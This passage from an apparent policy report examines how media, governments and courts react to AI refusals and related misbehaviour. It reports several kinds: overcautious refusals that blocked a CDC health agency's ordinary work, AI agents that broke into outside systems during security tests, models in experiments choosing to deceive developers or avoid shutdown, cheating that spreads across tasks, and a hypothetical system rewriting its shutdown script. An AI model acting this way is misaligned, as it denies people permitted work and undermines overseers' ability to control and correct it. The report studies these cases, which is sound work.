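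News coverage could even rise while dramatic refusals became rarer. As an invented example, suppose developers cut them from ten a day to one, while the share that reporters noticed rose from 1% to 20%. There would then be a story every five days instead of every ten. Because the number of stories also depends on how hard people are looking, anyone who wants to know whether AI systems are becoming less obedient needs to put the same requests to successive models and count the refusals.

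### When the stories become training data

Machines do have one feedback loop that Wilkins could not have anticipated. Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and that text includes news and fiction about AI. A model trained on many stories about disobedient AI might learn that AIs disobey.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several versions of a fairly small model from scratch. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most material about AI, including fiction about evil computers such as HAL. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two options, one of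 them tempting but "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

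Existing writing about AI seems to have made the models somewhat worse. Adding more bad stories had only a small further effect, and only in scenarios those stories covered. Good stories had a much larger effect in both columns.

Commercial developers also give their models a second stage of training to behave as assistants. After a simple version of this, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour chose misaligned options less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Timing appears to matter, because the stories could have a lasting effect if the researchers added them near the end of pretraining.

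These models were far less capable than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is a weak test of what an agent would do. The artificial documents were also much more concentrated than news coverage, with nearly 2,800 bad stories for each scenario they covered. The scenarios mostly concerned deception and resistance, so the experiment does not show whether stories about refusals would make a model refuse more.

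Other experiments support the basic mechanism but suggest that developers can override it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models cheated more after reading that AI systems often cheat on their tasks, and less after reading the opposite. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used larger models, with up to about 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). A model first read documents about dispatchers who chose ships according to a fair-minded charter, then trained on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

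The researchers then changed 2% of the examples so that they favoured profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, but endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), documents likewise persuaded a model that a certain kind of cheating was compatible with good behaviour, but once the model had learned to cheat, its misbehaviour still spread to other tasks.

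At least in these artificial settings, a few examples of what to do can apparently outweigh a great deal of other training text. News about disobedient AI is therefore unlikely to make the next generation of models disobedient if developers train them carefully. For the same reason, good stories about AI probably won't make up for careless training.

### The agent break-ins of 2026

From late July 2026, leading AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had entered real outside systems during security tests. The agents had overreached rather than refused, but the case is a good test of the amplification framework. Few events fit the list of high-signal events better, since the agents, like the leaking waste, had gone beyond where their managers thought they were contained.

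Much of the coverage that autumn was alarmed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the risk of AI evading human control, once "the stuff of science fiction," was becoming a more pressing concern. In September, the technology site Futurism covered a Politico poll in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). But it had already published Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026) in June, several weeks before the disclosures. Other headlines were calmer, such as that of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which said Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

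Several polls from September and October seem to show a public frightened of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll from late September in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, most Americans did not see AI as an existential threat. The difference between the YouGov and Quinnipiac results does not necessarily mean that opinion changed, because people can be somewhat concerned that AI could become a threat without believing that it is one.

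Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question before and after the disclosures, which makes its polls the best comparison. In March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did, which Quinnipiac described as "little changed". Fear of rogue agents could have grown without changing answers to a question about daily life, but a general turn against AI should have raised the figure.

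Polls on the speed of AI development also show no clear jump. A Fox News poll in January found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May, and AP-NORC's 64% falls between the two. The pollsters used different samples and wording, so these figures cannot show a decline either, but most Americans held this view before they heard about the break-ins.

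Over a longer period, opinion of AI has become more negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views. Four of the five ended before the disclosures. In one of those four, conducted by the Pew Research Center in June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

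The data therefore fit a trend that began well before the break-ins better than a jump afterwards. The main evidence for a jump is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September. Concern may well have risen faster that month, but YouGov had been reporting increases since early 2025, when the share expecting AI to harm society rose from 34% to 40% in a few months. AI company leaders were also publicly calling for a slowdown at the time, which could have raised concern too. Such warnings have high signal value of their own because they come from the people who build the technology. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked its poll to "warnings from industry figures".

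Even after the disclosures, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results suggest that many people would respond to an alarming refusal by asking what the company had done.

Amplification can happen even when poll numbers stay steady, because an event can make people care more about an opinion they already hold. Pollsters interviewed by The Argument, an American magazine, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. One pollster worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters. Institutions can also react without waiting for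 voters, as the European Commission did when it reportedly questioned companies about the break-ins.

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI. In the Netherlands, opinion of ChatGPT was about the same at the end of 2023 as at the start, despite heavy coverage. A refusal that Americans saw as confirming their fears might seem to people in many other countries like a fault in a product they like.

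## How a government reacted: Anthropic and the US Department of War

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not let the Department of War use Claude for every lawful purpose. The lawsuits that followed made many of both sides' emails and memos public, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how the government reacted to the company's refusal. Nothing in Anthropic's California case suggests that Claude itself ever declined a military order, and the only refusals by the model that came up there involved a public health agency.

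### Two limits in a contract

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, mostly from undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. By January 2026 the usage policy for Claude Gov allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system would kill without a human decision.

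Both limits were provider restrictions that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. A monitoring system scored prompts for risk but could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The Department seemed untroubled by this arrangement at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

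In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said Anthropic believed that AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

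The first reason is a claim about a product that better engineering could one day make untrue. The second is partly a judgement about what the law should forbid, which helps explain why officials resented hearing it from a supplier.

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Newspapers began to report the disagreement while Amodei and the Department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, kept exchanging polite emails and draft clauses. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

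Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second as essential. Both threats make sense as responses to a corporate veto, since a government that objects to a supplier's limits can either replace the supplier or override it.

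### The orders of 27 February

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted.

At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that the United States would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase out Anthropic's products and threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

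The posts combine the corporate veto and political bias frames. Neither post mentions a fault in Claude, which Hegseth had praised three days earlier. In moral panic theory's terms, the folk devil was the company and its executives rather than Claude.

Agencies acted within hours. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

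The official justification came after the posts. Michael's four-page memo is dated 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Michael had just described the company as an unacceptable national security threat, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the memo and concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic while still hoping for a deal.

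The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April the company offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials discussed ways to collaborate, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model.

### From an off switch to a poisoned model

A contract dispute alone doesn't make a supplier dangerous, so officials also needed an argument about what Claude might do. Michael first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought somebody had crossed its "redlines". He described Claude as a black box that a hostile party controlled and that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

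Anthropic answered with technical evidence that the government did not rebut. Once the Department installs a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. An "update" means training a new model to replace the old one. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it.

Michael repeated the warning about a shutdown in a sworn declaration on 17 March. A week later he filed another that discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the California court that their real concern was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a future version. A Lawfare report on the case describes the same concern about undisclosed guardrails in the product. Lin took the change of argument as a sign that the stated reasons were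 a pretext.

In an interview with CNBC, Michael also complained about the policy preferences that Anthropic builds into Claude through its constitution, the published document that sets out the values Claude is meant to have. This complaint did not depend on secrecy. It comes closest to an objection to principled refusals, because a company could delete both limits from its contract and still supply a model trained to hesitate over the same tasks.

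The argument about updates deserves more weight than Lin gave it. Testers find only the behaviour they think to look for. A tester who gave Claude Opus 5.5 the autonomy story with the sure option first would have seen almost no refusals. The covert limits on Claude Fable 5 cannot have been a reason for the designation, since they came after it and applied to a commercial product. They still make the fear of hidden limits harder to dismiss.

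This argument is a problem for the government because it applies to every supplier. The government's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. That left their claim that trust had broken down, for which they cited incidents from before the designation.

In one incident, an Anthropic executive asked a military software contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from a small site that covers AI, identifies the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had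 no objection to that use. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics or about whether Claude could do the job.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said, in explanation, that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have sounded like a veto to an official who imagined an officer having to phone a software company during an attack.

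### The CDC incident

The other incident is the only one in the record in which Claude itself refused. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial version of Claude, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov, and the model declined some of the agency's prompts. Lin's order doesn't describe the prompts, but a public health agency's ordinary work could resemble the requests that a commercial model's safeguards are meant to block.

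After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its mission. In an email during the contract talks with the Department of War, Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved". Nothing in the record suggests that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

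By this report's definitions, these refusals were accidental. The safeguards may have worked as Anthropic designed them for the public, but nobody had intended them to obstruct a government health agency. If Anthropic and the Department of War had stayed on good terms, hardly anyone outside the CDC would have heard about the refusals.

The CDC had treated the fault as a support problem, but government lawyers referred to it repeatedly in the court case. They listed it alongside Anthropic's questions about military uses, its two contractual limits and the episode involving Palantir as reasons the Department had lost trust in the company.

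The incident does justify a narrower conclusion, that safeguards written for the public can interrupt official work. A military planner could reasonably want proof that Claude Gov would not do the same. But testing or a different version of the model would address that concern, and the CDC did get a remedy. The refusals are not evidence of whether Anthropic would sabotage an army. They were taken as a sign of that risk only after the government had come to distrust the company for other reasons, and a harmless error by any supplier could be reinterpreted in the same way.

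### Two laws and two rulings

The Department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and designations under each must be challenged in a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, first enacted in the 2011 defence act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
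| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Whether Anthropic fitted the definition | No | Yes |
| Whether the government punished speech | Yes | No |
| Whether the lack of advance notice mattered | Yes | No, because Anthropic later had its say and lost |
| Result | 27 August: designation set aside | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

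In California, Lin had suspended the government's actions in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On the free speech claim, a company alleging retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

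Lin thought Anthropic had met each requirement. The company had argued in public about the proper limits on military AI. The punishment came one day after Amodei's statement, in posts that attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", "rhetoric" and "ideology". Michael also complained in his memo that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government could not show that the contract dispute alone would have led to the same result, because the two limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm.

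She also held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage, not open insistence on a contract term. The Department had skipped steps too. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided this one. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

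The appeals court was more cautious about interfering from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, calling that order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

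The judges were divided at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas focused more on the next version of Claude, which the military would soon need and which might behave quite differently from the current one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) said Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

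Katsas wrote the September majority opinion, which Rao joined. They held that the 2018 law's broader definition of risk requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the central passage, in which Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of an off switch didn't help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a replacement. The majority did not think the military could be expected to keep using old models "trapped in amber". On speech, the majority held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

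Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, including "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

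The two courts could disagree about whether Anthropic posed a risk without contradicting each other, because the laws define risk differently. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, which supports the majority. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and officials who only wanted a compliant supplier had no need to forbid other suppliers, such as a maker of army boots, from buying Claude for their accounting. The Department probably dropped Anthropic because of the refusal, but the public argument is probably why the punishment went so much further.

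On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, Claude stays out of the Department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider federal ban.

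### The best case for each side

The Department's most persuasive argument is about democracy. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces within laws that Congress writes. If those laws permit too much surveillance, Congress can change them, whereas Amodei was not elected to do so. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin underestimated the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful military uses.

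That uncertainty is more dangerous in combat. Commanders can plan around what they know a system won't do, but if they discover a limit during an attack, they may lose soldiers before the company can explain the refusal.

A Pentagon spokesman denied that the Department wanted mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement, Fox News reported. If that is true, the two limits would have restricted the military little in practice. The argument would then have been almost entirely about who sets such limits, which may be why neither side gave way.

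Anthropic's case rests on how openly it refused. It stated its limits in advance, explained what it thought Claude could not safely do, and offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier. A manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose ought to be able to write that into the contract, particularly when the purpose is killing people. In its petition for a rehearing, the company argued that the September ruling would expose other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Suppliers who expect punishment may keep quiet about what their systems cannot do, and the military would then discover those weaknesses during operations.

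These arguments conflict less than the two sides' rhetoric implies. Elected control of the military is a good reason for the Department to stop buying Claude, which Lin said it was free to do, but a poor reason to call an American company a national security risk or to frighten off its other customers.

### The public, customers and rivals

In a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. 67% said that companies have a responsibility to set limits on AI even if the government disagrees. If both figures describe the whole sample, at least 23% of respondents sided with Anthropic on the general question but had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

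The question is easy to agree with because "responsibility" is an attractive word. Someone who wants companies to prevent misuse in general may still think that soldiers should decide how to fight. Pollsters would probably get a very different answer if they asked whether a private company should be able to overrule military commanders. The 67% figure also isn't evidence of much faith in AI companies, since most Americans distrust their leaders. People may want more than one check on the technology.

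Downloads of Claude's app rose during the dispute. Some new users may have wanted to reward Anthropic, and others may just have heard the name for the first time. They risked nothing by choosing Claude, whereas a military contractor that did so could have lost its contracts. The government pointed to reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as a sign that the label had done no harm. Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended the ban by then. For the same reason, the growth doesn't show that a company can defy a government and prosper.

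Organised opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. The supporters who filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Anthropic (2026) noted in its own brief that no outside party had yet appeared on the Department's side. People who file legal briefs are not a representative sample of the public. Still, officials tried to cast Anthropic as an enemy of respectable society, and a mixed group of respectable people and organisations defended it, as McRobbie and Thornton's criticism of Cohen would lead us to expect.

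News organisations described the same ruling in different words. Defense News used "blacklisting", which suggests punishment, in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), while ABC News used the official term, "designation", in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. The memo didn't influence the designation, since The Information published it afterwards, but government lawyers cited it in court as further evidence of hostility.

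Many employees of Anthropic's rivals took its side. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage the people who best understand the technology from discussing how it could go catastrophically wrong. Four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic in Washington. They had a commercial reason, because the government could punish their members in the same way. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared this.

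### Whether other governments would react this way

Constantin argues that the fight could not have happened this way in Europe. Much of it did depend on American conditions. Hegseth had two laws that let him exclude a supplier on security grounds, and Trump could condemn a company as "woke" and expect millions of people to know what he meant.

The worry about a corporate veto should carry over to other countries more readily, and it could even be stronger there. A European or Asian defence ministry that buys Claude depends on a company that is subject to American courts and, as this case showed, to pressure from American presidents. If Anthropic refused a request from such a ministry, officials might suspect that the US government was behind the refusal. The ministry would find it much harder to compel a foreign company to supply it, so it would be more likely to look for a domestic system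 or an open model that it could run and modify itself. It might do this quietly, and without a lawsuit or an angry post, the public would have little to react to.

### If Claude itself had refused

The dispute is good evidence about one kind of refusal, in which a company publicly says no to a powerful customer after months of negotiation. A model's refusal of an order during an operation would differ in almost every respect. It would come without warning, with no draft clause to argue over, and at first nobody would know whether the model had acted on a value, been blocked by a filter or misunderstood a sentence.

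If the model itself refused an order, officials would probably still direct their anger at the company. They did so here even when their arguments were about the model, and a government cannot usefully threaten Claude. In this case, the Department had only a hypothetical example of its worst fear, that its AI would stop working when soldiers needed it. Officials might be angrier after a real refusal in combat.

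It is less certain that officials would distinguish a principled refusal from an accidental one. In the CDC incident, the agency encountered refusals while relations were good, reported no suspicion of anyone and accepted a fix. Another part of the government cited the same refusals as grounds for distrust once relations were bad. This is a single incident, and lawyers in litigation use any evidence that helps their case, but it suggests that the state of the relationship may matter more than the cause of the refusal.

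Good intentions might not protect the company in court either. Lin's ruling protects what Anthropic said about its limits, and she read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts, so a model that refused openly might fall outside it. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law is much less favorable to developers. If training Claude counts as manipulating it, and the company's reasons are irrelevant, a developer that trained a model to decline certain military tasks could pose a supply chain risk even if it had published the rule beforehand and the model had applied it correctly. No court has yet decided such a case.

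## How law and regulators are likely to respond

The Department of War punished Anthropic with laws that Congress had passed years earlier for other purposes. Legislators can also write new laws after an alarm, sometimes badly. In *Panic Policy Making*, Brisbin and Hunter (2015) developed a framework to explain why North American governments banned particular dog breeds after reports of bites. It combines the sociology of moral panics with research on how people respond to risk and on sudden policy changes. Britain had already introduced a similar ban in 1991.

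### Three alarms and their outcomes

In May 1991 pit bull terriers badly injured a man, Frank Tempest, and a six-year-old girl, Rucksana Khan. The home secretary made a statement to the House of Commons on 22 May, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. He presented the Dangerous Dogs Bill on 4 June, and it became law on 25 July, eleven weeks after the attack on Tempest. The Act banned four types of dog, however gentle the individual dog. *Responses to the issue of status dogs* (Harding, 2022) cites research that police enforced the Act vigorously for a short time and then patchily. A review five years later found no significant reduction in bites. *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018), a report by MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, states that hospital admissions for dog attacks in England rose by 81% between 2005 and 2017.

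The panic over MySpace, a popular American social network, led to a bill that never became law. The Deleting Online Predators Act would have made many schools and libraries block social networks for minors. The House of Representatives passed it by 410 votes to 15, but the Senate never voted on it. Ramasastry (2006), in *Why the Delete Online Predators Act Won't Delete Predatory Behavior*, criticised the bill shortly after the House vote. Marwick (2008), in *To Catch a Predator?*, linked it to news coverage of adults who used MySpace to find children, and argued that the media had built the panic from a few sensational cases. An expert task force later found that sites like MySpace did not seem to have increased the overall risk of sexual solicitation, according to the magazine Reason.

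California used existing law to act against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits but left those of its rival Waymo in place. The department said Cruise's cars were unsafe and that the company had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, and a law firm it hired found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

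### Why some responses last

The dog ban has lasted 35 years without much evidence that it works. Lord Gardiner, a minister, gave the committee one reason when he said that if the government lifted the ban and deaths rose, people would ask, "What on earth have you done?" Ministers don't face that question for keeping the ban. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) reports that judges called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" in 2008. The government still added a fifth type, the XL Bully, at the end of 2023, which *Dangerous Dogs* (Weir, 2024) calls "another reactive action". Countryfile's *Two years on* reported that recorded dog offences rose by 4% the next year.

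Some of the evidence against the ban is weaker than it looks. The committee reported that legal breeds accounted for about 80% of the incidents involving dangerously out-of-control dogs that London police recorded in 2015–16. If banned types accounted for the other 20%, they were heavily over-represented, since only 3,530 of them were legally registered in 2018. The ban may have correctly identified dangerous dogs without addressing most attacks. In November 2026 a British taskforce made 20 recommendations that focused on owners rather than breeds, according to Tierwelt's *Hundebisse* (2026).

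The MySpace bill had to pass a second chamber, and it had organised opponents, including the American Library Association. It might also have failed in court. *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (Technology Liberation Front, 2008) recounts how Congress banned "indecent" online material in 1996, after Time magazine publicised a bogus study claiming that 83.5% of online images were pornographic, and how the courts struck the ban down. AI companies could similarly challenge a law on what chatbots must or must not answer, but they might not win. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

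The Cruise suspension worked better because an agency that already issued permits could stop one company over a specific fault. Most countries require no such permit for AI chatbots, so a legislature that wanted to act quickly might ban a model or company by name, as Parliament did with dog breeds. Police told the committee that fighting breeds had been crossbred so much that many dogs now fell just outside the ban. A ban on a named AI model would go out of date faster, because developers replace models every few months. Animal behaviour researchers also warned the committee that calling some dogs dangerous implies that the rest are safe. An agency that banned Claude for refusing orders might likewise assume its replacement was safe and not test it.

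### Rules that AI must stop or comply

Lawmakers have already started to regulate whether AI systems obey people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

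Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves room for AI systems to refuse orders, but not to resist being overridden or shut down. A hiring system that declined to rank candidates by ethnicity would satisfy it if staff could set its answer aside and switch it off, whereas a system that rewrote its own shutdown script would violate it. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

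California nearly adopted a more direct shutdown duty. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the models they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, omits the shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

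President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* was partly a response to complaints about refusals. One of its examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for people of other races. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. If a supplier breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

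An accidental refusal should not break this rule, because nobody intended it. A principled refusal might break it if officials thought the principle was ideological, although a supplier that had published its own rules would have a defence. A contracting officer may have only the supplier's word for whether a refusal was accidental or principled.

### Rules that punish a failure to refuse

Other laws push developers to make their models refuse more. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This law punishes publication, so it does not directly require an image generator to refuse. The EU has gone further and banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2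 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month.

Some governments have restricted AI systems without waiting for a specific law. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users got it to produce sexualised images of real women and children.

The rules on weapons are less direct. Senate Bill 53 counts expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish their plans for such risks and follow them, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require models to refuse any particular question. A developer could comply with a broad filter, like the one Anthropic used for Fable 5, or a narrow one, as long as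 it followed its published plan.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so a refusal alone would not be enough. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time.

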